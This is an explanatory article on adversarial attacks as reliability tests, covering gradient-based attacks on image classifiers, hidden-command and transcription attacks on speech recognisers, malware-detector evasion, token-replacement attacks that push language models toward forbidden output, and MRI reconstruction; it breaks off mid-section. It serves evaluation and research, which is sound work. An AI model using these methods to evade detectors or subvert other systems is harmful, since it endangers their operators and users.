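# Adversarial attacks as reliability tests for AI systems beyond image classifiers

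## What is an adversarial attack, and why use one as a test?

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for an input on which a trained AI system fails. It usually starts from an ordinary input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph, and looks for a slightly changed version that the system gets wrong. Researchers developed most of these procedures on image classifiers. They now also use them on speech recognisers, medical scanners, weather models, robots, game-playing programs and language models, often to learn how reliable these systems are even when no attacker is expected.

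The idea is older than the image experiments that made it famous. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple classifier and leave it readable. In work from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, altered malicious PDF files so that several kinds of detector missed them, and recommended such attacks to designers choosing between classifiers. Wide attention came when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made barely visible changes to photographs that led AlexNet, then a leading image network, to label a whole set of them as ostriches. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problems of those years as simple, with a clear goal and a clear limit,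 such as changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. They consider even these problems largely unsolved, and research has meanwhile moved on to language models, where both the goal and the limit are harder to state.

### From a classifier to an attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It receives each input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. It combines these with its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. A loss function converts the scores into a single number that grows as the correct label scores worse. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over a collection of examples. An adversarial attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

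The attack uses the gradient to guide that adjustment. For each number in the input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases slightly. The change that the attack makes is called the perturbation, and the budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the test allows. For images, the size of a perturbation is usually measured by the largest change to any single pixel. Other tests limit the perturbation's overall length or how many numbers it changes.

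A classifier with three inputs can show how an attack works. It multiplies the inputs by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, adds the products, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For the input (1, 1, −0.5), the score is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the answer is "yes", which we assume is correct. The attack has a budget of 0.2 per number. To lower the score, it subtracts 0.2 from each number with a positive weight and adds 0.2 to the number with a negative weight. The input becomes (0.8, 1.2, −0.7) and the score becomes 0.4 − 0.36 − 0.14 = −0.1, so the answer changes to "no".

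Someone who didn't know the weights and moved each number up or down by 0.2 at random would produce one of eight patterns. Only two of them flip the label. One is the attack's own pattern, and the other differs from it only in the third number and brings the score to −0.02. The other six leave the score between 0.02 and 0.30.

A blind guess, then, works a quarter of the time with three numbers but almost never with thousands. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the classifier has *n* weights of average magnitude *m*, the attack shifts the score by ε·*m*·*n*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the combined effect of random changes typically grows only with the square root of *n*,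 so with 10,000 inputs the attack moves the score about a hundred times as far.

Experiments on handwritten digits support this. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues compared attacks with random noise. They found that 51% of answers were still correct when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but none were correct when an attack added perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

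### Two measures of robustness, and why exact answers are rare

Average-case reliability is a system's performance on typical inputs, and worst-case reliability its performance on the hardest input that the test allows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out two common ways to put a figure on the worst case. One is the worst-case loss within a budget:

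$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label, *f* is the classifier, *L* is the loss, and *D*(*x*, *x*′) is the size of the change from *x* to *x*′. The maximum runs over every changed input within the budget. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the inputs that the system meets, in their usual proportions. The other measure drops the budget and records how far away the nearest failure lies:

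$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')\ne y} D(x,x')\right]$$

For the three-number classifier, both inner problems have exact answers. Within a budget of 0.2, the lowest possible score is −0.1. The smallest change that causes a failure is just over 0.1 per number. That threshold is the score, 0.1, divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the corresponding formula for linear classifiers in general, which divides by the length of the weight vector when the budget limits the length of the perturbation.

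Neural networks have no such formula. Many consist largely of units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem is easy, but *n* units allow up to 2ⁿ choices. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They worked on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had only 300 units, but 2³⁰⁰ is a 91-digit number. Their method still proved several properties of these networks because in practice it could ignore many of the units.

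Exact methods have improved a lot since then, but they still run out of time on modest networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 checks on six networks that sort small images. Each check must determine whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label; a proof that none does is called a certificate. The networks were trained with a method designed for such proofs, and the program that ran the checks later won the competition. It still failed to settle 2,994 of the checks within 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for one network.

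Testers therefore approximate, using different methods for average-case and worst-case reliability. Carlini and colleagues point out that the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs is often enough to estimate average-case reliability. Sampling does not find the maximum loss, so testers use an attack to search for it, which bounds the true value from one side only. If the attack finds a failing input, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on that input, and the nearest failure is at most as far away. An attack that finds no failure does not show that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

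### Projected gradient descent

The standard search for this purpose is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their tests. With a budget on each number it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
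3. Move every number by a small step α, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. If a number now lies further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising. Then start again from another random point, and keep the worst input found overall.

As a formula, one round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

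where *xᵗ* is the input after *t* rounds, θ stands for the weights, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, sgn keeps only its signs, *S* is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the projection back into that set. The word "descent" is a little confusing for a procedure that raises the loss; it refers to descent on the negative of the loss. On the three-number classifier, with α = 0.05 and the original input as the starting point, the procedure reaches (0.8, 1.2, −0.7) after four rounds and stays there.

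A single step of the full size ε would have worked just as well in that case, because the slopes of a linear score never change. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, and argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, found that the networks it measured were markedly non-linear even within a small perturbation of an input, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic about many small changes still holds for linear models, but a network's gradient soon changes as the input moves away from its starting point, so projected gradient descent recomputes it in every round.

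To test how close the search comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, though they conceded that much higher, isolated maxima may exist. Repeated runs of one algorithm are good evidence that it is consistent, but weaker evidence about regions it never reaches.

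### Threat models

A test needs a threat model, a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by similar criteria. A claim of robustness means little without these stated assumptions. For example, an attacker who may change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog, and the classifier is then right to change its label.

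The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, the attacker usually wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and may have no interest in making a harmless one raise an alarm. What the attacker can change also depends on the type of input. When Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors, they could not feasibly remove content from a file, and adding content could alter several of the detector's measurements at once.

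Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, including its weights, which projected gradient descent in its plain form requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, perhaps with scores or perhaps just the final label, and has to work by trial and error. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker can tell from the system's purpose roughly what kind of data it was trained on. They call the cases in between gray-box.

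A tester who lacks the access needed to compute an attack on a model can compute it on another model and try it on the first. This is called a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two digit-reading networks of different sizes. Perturbations computed on the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller one, while random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors.

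An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes for the particular system under test. A static attack set, by contrast, is a fixed collection of attacks prepared before the system was built or changed. Carlini and colleagues put little trust in non-adaptive attacks, because an off-the-shelf attack can fail simply because it doesn't suit the system, even when other inputs would still make the system fail.

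The result is usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack causes the failure defined in the threat model. A rate measured at only one attack budget can be misleading. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against attacks of increasing strength, since a classifier that does better on clean inputs may fail sooner as attacks get stronger.

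### Three reasons for testing, and three different tests

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for measuring robustness in this way.

One reason to use adversarial attacks as tests is that some systems have real attackers. Spammers want to get past filters, malware writers past detectors, and advertisers past ad-blockers, and a laboratory attack imitates what they will try. This reason does not fit an example that papers often cite, tampering with road signs to mislead self-driving cars. Carlini and colleagues remark that few people would have a financial motive to do so.

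A car can meet a bad input by chance even when nobody is attacking it, and an attack can find failures that random testing would probably miss. Suppose that a system fails on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so the system will almost always appear as reliable as one that never fails. Yet a camera that takes thirty pictures a second produces a billion of them in a little over a year, and a thousand such cameras do so in about nine hours. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable attacker tries hard to cause a failure and cannot, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will cause one either. A successful attack proves that a bad input exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary use would produce one.

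The remaining reason is to compare machines with people. Machines match or beat people at Go, chess and common image-recognition tests, but perturbations that would not fool a person can reduce a classifier to random guessing. Carlini and colleagues regard this gap as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. They also note that some adversarial images seem to fool people who see them only briefly, so people need to be tested too.

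The design of an adversarial test should depend on its purpose. To test a spam filter against real spammers, the simulated attacker should have only the abilities spammers have, which are to send messages and perhaps to see which ones arrive. The changes to a message can be large as long as it still works as spam, and the test should count a failure only when spam reaches the inbox. To test the worst-case reliability of a car's vision system, the attacker should have full access to the weights, even if no outsider ever will, because this makes the search for failures more thorough. The allowed perturbations must then cover what roads and weather can do to an image, such as glare, dirt or an odd viewing angle. A test that compares a model with people should use changes that people think leave the right answer the same, and should check that people do think so.

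A limit of 8/255 per pixel matches none of these purposes well. Carlini and colleagues admit that budgets of this kind are highly limited and do not correspond to real threats, but argue that a system that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Rando and colleagues likewise call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient. This is an informed judgement that neither paper proves. It supports using a small pixel budget as a first test, but passing that test does not show that a system can handle rain or a determined spammer.

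## How is an attack on an image classifier adapted to another kind of system?

Projected gradient descent works well on image classifiers because four conditions hold. The attacker can change every pixel slightly, a wrong label is clearly a failure, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can be computed, and any set of brightness values within the normal range is still an image. Most other systems don't meet all four conditions, so a tester has to decide again what the attacker may change, what counts as failure, how to choose a search direction, and how to keep the altered input valid.

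These decisions constrain one another. For example, a malware writer could alter any byte of a program, but most alterations would stop it from running, so the test can allow only changes that keep the program working. Researchers had to answer all four questions again for speech recognition, and experiments since 2018 show which of their answers worked.

### A transcript is not a label

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser. Its input, like an image, is a long list of numbers, with 16,000 readings of the sound wave per second. An image classifier computes one score per category, but no program could list a score for every possible sentence. DeepSpeech instead divides the sound into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters, the space, and a blank that stands for no character.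 One second of sound therefore allows 28⁵⁰ sequences of symbols, a 73-digit number.

There is also a problem of timing. The transcripts used for training contain the words of a recording but not the moment at which each letter occurs. DeepSpeech's training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), deals with this by adding up every possible timing. An alignment is a sequence with one symbol per frame. To turn it into text, one merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b blank blank b" becomes "abb". The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a text is the sum over all its alignments. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

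$$\mathrm{CTC}(f(x),p)=-\log\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(p)}\ \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here *p* is the text, Π(*p*) is the set of its alignments, and the last term is the probability that the network assigns to the symbol π*ᵢ* in frame *i*.

Suppose, for example, that the network gives "a", "b" and the blank probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the first of two frames, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in the second. Three alignments produce the text "a": "a a" (0.20), "a blank" (0.25) and "blank a" (0.12). Their probabilities add up to 0.57, which gives a loss of 0.56. The text "b" has a probability of 0.15 and a loss of 1.90. An attacker who wants the system to write "b" changes the sound to lower the loss for "b", and doesn't need to decide beforehand which frame the "b" should occupy.

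A real recording can be aligned with a transcript in too many ways to list, but a standard algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the alignments frame by frame, reusing its partial results. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient of this sum with respect to each audio sample by working backward through the network and the step that converts sound into frequencies.

They also needed a stricter definition of a successful attack, because almost any attack can make a recogniser misspell a word, which is of little use to an attacker. They counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched their chosen phrase letter for letter. Researchers who only want to spoil the transcript usually report the word error rate instead, which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number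 of extra words.

### Loudness in place of pixel distance

For the size of a perturbation δ, Carlini and Wagner compared its peak with the peak of the recording *x*, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i|-20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB a hundredth. Their search then minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot \mathrm{CTC}(f(x+\delta),p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

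where *c* sets the balance between a quiet perturbation and the wanted phrase *p*. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the limit τ and continued until it found nothing more. The procedure thus looks for the nearest failure rather than for the worst loss within a fixed budget.

The researchers tested the attack on DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, using 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and ten wrong phrases for each recording. Every attack succeeded, and each took about an hour on one graphics card. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording's peak, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence required louder perturbations, at −20 dB, and making it write 50 characters per second, the most it can produce, required −18 dB. An empty transcript was the easiest result to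 produce, and perturbations below −45 dB were enough for any phrase.

The CTC loss is somewhat inefficient for this search because it still falls when letters that are already right become more probable. So Carlini and Wagner fixed the alignment from their first attack and adjusted only the frames where the target symbol was not yet the most probable. This lowered the average distortion to −38 dB, but the results worked reliably only when DeepSpeech picked the most probable symbol in each frame. When it compared many alignments before choosing a text, the transcript was often close to the target phrase but did not match it.

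The fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, could cause errors but not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the conversion into frequencies and the network's many repeated stages, which make the output strongly non-linear.

Peak loudness is only a rough guide to what people hear because a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) calculated how much sound the original recording would hide at each moment and frequency, and penalised only the part of the perturbation above that threshold.

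*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) shows that a perturbation can become louder and also harder to hear. The paper uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the recording with that of the perturbation, so a lower ratio means a louder perturbation. When Szurley and Kolter added a masking penalty to their attack, the ratio fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but an automatic rating of speech quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5.

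### From the sound file to the room

All these attacks fed a sound file directly to the recogniser. When Carlini and Wagner played their files through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, the attack no longer worked. Even random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech made it fail. The search had reduced each perturbation to the lowest level that still succeeded, which left no margin for disturbance. Playback in a room disturbs the sound considerably, because walls add delayed copies of it, and loudspeakers and microphones add noise and cut off some frequencies.

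Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, accounted for the distortion caused by playing and recording sound when they searched for a perturbation. They restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, added random noise, and applied echoes from a collection of 615 recordings to each candidate. They then hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two four-second clips of music and played them to DeepSpeech from half a metre away and over FM radio. For each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, they found a version that worked in all ten plays by both routes.

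The perturbations were much louder than those in the direct attacks. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music. Without the echoes, the attack on "hello world" succeeded only when the perturbation was more powerful than the music, and without the frequency limit or the noise it did not succeed at all. The perfect scores may overstate how reliable the attacks are, because Yakura and Sakuma used the same ten plays to choose these versions from about 500 candidates per combination.

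Simulated room echoes can replace recorded ones. *Imperio* (2019) used them to attack an older type of speech recogniser that is only partly a neural network. The attacks worked in different rooms and without a direct path from loudspeaker to microphone, and they were more robust with simulated echoes than with recorded ones. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) used a neural network to generate new echoes during the search.

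It is still hard to make a speech recogniser transcribe an exact phrase chosen by the attacker when the audio is played through the air. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) tested this on wav2vec 2.0, a widely used open speech model, with a portable loudspeaker and a laptop microphone. The search for adversarial audio accounted for more than 700 simulated rooms, the frequency limits of ordinary devices, and random shifts in time, since a live recogniser may start its frames at any point. The best version produced the exact phrase in four plays out of ten, compared with two without the device limits, one without the time shifts, and none without the simulated rooms.

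Protopopov also found that a masking penalty made the attack more successful, even though one would expect a quieter perturbation to do worse. However, the searches with the penalty ran much longer (11.5 hours against one hour for the full version), so the extra search time may explain some of the improvement.

An attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong has an easier task. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) played attacked versions of 100 English utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for ordinary speech played and recorded in the same way, so the equipment and the room explain few of the errors.

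### Transfer between recognisers

The attacks on DeepSpeech and wav2vec 2.0 used the recognisers' weights, which commercial services keep private. Researchers have therefore recently studied how well an attack computed on an open model works on another model. Its success depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

Many organisations fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on public versions of three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, MMS and OpenAI's Whisper, and tried them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Although they kept the signal-to-noise ratio at 27 dB or more and never queried the fine-tuned models while computing the attacks, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

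Nafez and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models to resist such attacks, which lowered the average to 27.8%. Adaptive attacks, computed on a substitute model that the attacker had trained with the same defence, produced error rates of 37% to 49% on the defended Polish and Portuguese models, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks computed on the public model.

Attacks transfer less well between models with separate origins. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, trained an attack on wav2vec 2.0 and tried it on two other models. It raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a closely related model, from about 2% to as much as 19%. The error rate of a small version of Whisper stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both read the raw sound wave and choose symbols frame by frame. Whisper first converts the sound into frequencies,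 then writes its text one piece at a time, so it can use the preceding words to help interpret a damaged sound. Xie and colleagues say these differences probably explain the result, though they did not test each one separately.

The attack was designed for live speech. It records one to four seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and prepares a perturbation for the following three seconds. At best it raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate to 35.6%, while white noise of the same power changed the rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The 35.6% figure assumes that the computation takes no time, but it took 0.6 seconds on average. With a half-second delay, the error rate was between 16% and 21%.

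An attack may fail to transfer even between two sizes of the same model. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) searched for one short sound that makes Whisper end its transcript immediately when placed before any speech. A sound computed on the "small" version worked on 95% of recordings with that version and none with "tiny", while one computed on "tiny" worked on 80% with "tiny" and none with "small".

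Attackers can improve transfer by changing something that many recognisers rely on. Liao and colleagues altered a more abstract description of the speech instead of changing the sound wave directly. One network converts the recording into features, which are lists of numbers that reflect which speech sounds occur. The attack changes these features by up to a tenth of their overall size, and another network, called a vocoder, turns them back into sound.

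The attack was computed on the small version of Whisper, where it raised the word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%. Rebuilding the speech without the attack gave a rate of only 6.6%, so the conversion accounted for little of the increase. The attacked recordings also caused error rates of 53% on a large version of Whisper, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. On versions of the small model trained to resist perturbations of the sound wave, the strongest attack of that kind caused error rates of at most 39%, while the feature attack caused 67% to 71%. A recogniser that resists one kind of small change can therefore still fail badly under another that leaves the words just as clear to a person.

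In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked four ways of encoding speech at once, including Whisper's and HuBERT's, by altering recordings so that each encoding moved away from that of the original. On English speech from a single speaker, three commercial recognisers originally had word error rates between 2% and 4%. The attack raised these to 20% for Doubao, 46% for GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and 50% for iFlytek, while random noise of slightly greater power left all three below 7%. The perturbation was louder than Xie and colleagues', with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 dB instead of 20, which may also have helped it transfer.

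### What listeners notice

Whether people hear anything wrong depends mostly on whether the attack has to work when played aloud in a room. Qin and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with listeners recruited online. When the attack only had to work as a file, 23% of listeners thought a clip contained noise, compared with 19% for untouched clips and 66% for Carlini and Wagner's method. Listeners who compared an attacked clip with its original picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After Qin and colleagues made the attack robust to simulated rooms, 83% heard noise, compared with 6% for untouched clips in the same experiment.

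Listeners can notice that an audio clip sounds wrong without hearing what the system detects in it. Yakura and Sakuma played each of their six music clips to 25 people. For each clip, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, but nobody wrote down the hidden phrase. Protopopov's attacks still sounded like noise in the recording, and Zhang and colleagues aim only for noise that listeners find acceptable.

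Some attacks on sound files are harder to detect. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes attacks on programs that remove background noise from speech. The attacks made the programs' output unintelligible, yet 15 audio and multimedia researchers with good equipment were, on average, not significantly better than chance at telling attacked inputs from the originals. In a test of Liao and colleagues' feature attack, ten volunteers heard no difference in 86% of pairs. A much higher figure would be hard to reach if Qin and colleagues' listeners are typical, since they called two identical clips identical only 85% of the time.

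Unlike a hidden attack, a reliability test for speech can use changes that listeners notice, since places like cars and kitchens are noisy anyway. But the tester needs evidence that the words are still clear. Liao and colleagues also provide this evidence, reporting that people who transcribed the attacked speech got only 5.47% of the words wrong.

### General techniques for harder searches

The method that carried audio through a room applies to any input that the world will distort before it reaches the system. The attacker picks a range of distortions *R* and minimises the average loss over them:

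$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\big[L(f(r(x+\delta)),p)\big]$$

Each round of the search draws one or more distortions at random and uses the gradient through them to update the perturbation. For sound, the distortions are echoes, noise and shifts in time. For a printed patch in front of a robot's camera, they would be changes in angle, distance and lighting. The perturbation usually has to be larger to survive them. Carlini and Wagner had to make theirs about 10 dB louder to withstand random noise. Success also depends on how well the chosen distortions match the real ones. Qin and colleagues succeeded in about half to two-thirds of tests in simulated rooms they had not used in the search, but report that their audio did not fully work when played through the air.

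Some systems contain a step with no useful gradient. The simplest example is rounding. A tiny change to 3.2 still gives 3, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the input. MP3 compression involves rounding, so Carlini and Wagner ran the real compression to compute the output but calculated the gradient as if compression had left the sound unchanged. Individual updates are then often wrong, but the errors tend to average out over many updates. The attack still worked after compression, though the added noise had to be about 15 dB louder. Zhang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by attacking the encoded speech just before the system rounds it to a fixed set of units. A diffusion-based weather model poses a different problem, because the gradient has to pass through many successive steps.

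In a black-box test, the attacker cannot compute a gradient but can estimate one from the system's outputs. The three-number classifier from the beginning gives a score of 0.1 for the input (1, 1, −0.5). If the first number rises to 1.01, the score becomes 0.105. Dividing the change in the score, 0.005, by the change in the input, 0.01, gives 0.5, the hidden weight on the first number. Two more queries, one for each remaining number, reveal the other weights.

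The number of queries grows with the size of the input. A single step on one second of audio would need 16,001 queries. Attackers therefore often change all the numbers at once in a random direction, note whether the loss rises or falls, and average the results over several random directions. This estimate is noisy but needs far fewer queries. If the system returns only a final label, small changes to the input usually don't change it. The attacker can then start from a heavily altered input that already makes the system fail, and move it back towards the original for as long as the system still fails.

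A genetic algorithm needs no gradient either. It keeps a group of candidates, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and repeats. Yakura and Sakuma describe an early attack that used one to make a single-command speech recogniser output a chosen word. Another attack combined a genetic algorithm with estimated gradients to target DeepSpeech, but could produce phrases of at most two words. White-box attacks on DeepSpeech could already produce whole sentences, so a black-box search may fail more because it has limited information than because the system is robust.

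Text needs a different kind of search because nobody can raise a word by 0.01. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. The gradient with respect to those numbers gives an estimate of how the loss would change if another token took its place:

$$\Delta L\approx (e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_e L$$

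where *e* is the list of numbers for a token. A 20-token passage and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about a million single replacements. The formula ranks them all from one gradient calculation. Since it is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, the attacker runs the model on the most promising few hundred, keeps the best, and starts again. Without access to the gradient, the attacker can try replacements at random or have another language model suggest rewordings. The tester must also decide what makes the new text valid. A test of a system that judges film reviews, for example, has to make sure that a favourable review is still favourable after the changes.

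### Programs that must still run

Validity is hardest to satisfy in attacks on malware detectors. A program with a few wrong bytes may crash, and a malicious program that crashes does no harm, so classifying it as harmless is arguably correct. The test must therefore require that the altered program still does what the original did.

Many malware detectors classify a program from a list of its features, such as the permissions it requests or the functions it calls. A gradient can show which features to change, but the attacker then has to produce a real program with those features, and there may be no such program. Removing a permission can break the code that depends on it, while adding an unused one is much safer. For the same reason, Biggio and colleagues let their attack add content to PDF files but not remove any.

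In *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017) adapted an image-classifier attack to Android malware. They trained a neural network on a public collection of about 129,000 apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. Each app was represented by which features it had and which it lacked. The attack could only add features, and only those that could be added with a line in the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares what it uses. At each step, the attack used the gradient to choose the addition that would do most to make the app look harmless. It got 63% of the malicious apps past the detector.

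If an attack can only add to a malicious program, the altered program will probably still work. A stronger check is to build each altered program, run it in an isolated environment, and confirm that its harmful behaviour is unchanged. Without this check, a test may count an attack as successful even though no attacker could use the altered program.

The table lists typical choices for the main kinds of system. The attacker sometimes changes the system's surroundings rather than a file, and searches for an attack on a game-playing program by training an opponent.

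| System | Allowed change | Failure measure | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Small change to each pixel | Wrong label | Projected gradient descent |
| Speech recogniser, from a file | Quiet sound, or a small change to speech features | Chosen phrase, or word error rate | Gradient of the CTC loss or another transcript loss |
| Speech recogniser, through the air | Sound that a loudspeaker can play | Same, after playback and recording | Gradient averaged over rooms, devices and noise |
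| Malware detector | Additions that leave the program working | Malicious program passes as harmless | Gradient-guided choice of features, or queries |
| Medical scan reconstruction | Small change to the scanner's measurements | Error in the reconstructed image | Gradient through the reconstruction |
| Weather model | Small change to the observed state of the atmosphere | Error in the forecast | Gradient through the forecast steps |
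| Car or robot | Printed pattern or object in the camera's view | Missed object, or failed task | Gradient averaged over views and lighting |
| Go program | Legal moves by the opponent | Lost game | Reinforcement learning |
| Language model | Wording of the input | Forbidden or wrong output | Token replacement, or rewording by another model |

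## Are AI-reconstructed medical scans less stable than those made by older methods?

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. If the scanner measures all of them, a standard formula converts them into a picture. But the patient has to lie still during the scan, so scanners often skip most of the frequencies to save time. At 4x acceleration they measure about a quarter, and a program has to work out the rest of the picture.

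Neural networks now usually reconstruct medical scans more accurately than older programs. Whether they are also easier to disturb is disputed, and much of the evidence comes from adversarial attacks. These attacks stand in for disturbances that nobody can list in advance, such as a failing coil, a drifting magnet or a patient who moves. Nobody expects a real attacker inside a scanner, which *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) describes as a closed system.

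### Filling in the missing measurements

A scan follows the equation

$$y=\Phi x+e$$

where *x* is the true image, Φ is the measuring process, *e* is noise and *y* is the list of measurements. Because the scanner skips frequencies, *y* contains fewer numbers than *x*, and many images fit the same measurements. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The image could be (5, 5), (8, 2) or any other pair with that sum, so the program has to assume something about what images usually look like.

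Classical programs assume that images are simple in some way. They look for the image that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|y-\Phi x\|_2^2+\lambda R(x)$$

The first term grows as the image differs more from the measurements, the second grows as the image becomes less simple, and λ sets the balance between them. In total-variation minimisation, *R* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the method favours images with uniform areas and few edges. For the two-pixel scan, it would give (5, 5). Another common method, ℓ1-minimisation, favours images that can be described with a small number of wavelets (short, localised wave patterns).

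A neural network learns from earlier scans what images usually look like. If the left pixel was nearly always brighter in those scans, the network might answer (8, 2). The U-Net, a widely used network, starts from a rough image computed from the incomplete measurements and cleans it up. VarNet, a more accurate network, also repeatedly corrects the image to fit the measurements.

### Attacks on networks alone

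Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, searched for a small change *r* to the image that would greatly change the output of a network *f*:

$$\max_r\ \tfrac12\|f(\Phi(x+r))-f(\Phi x)\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

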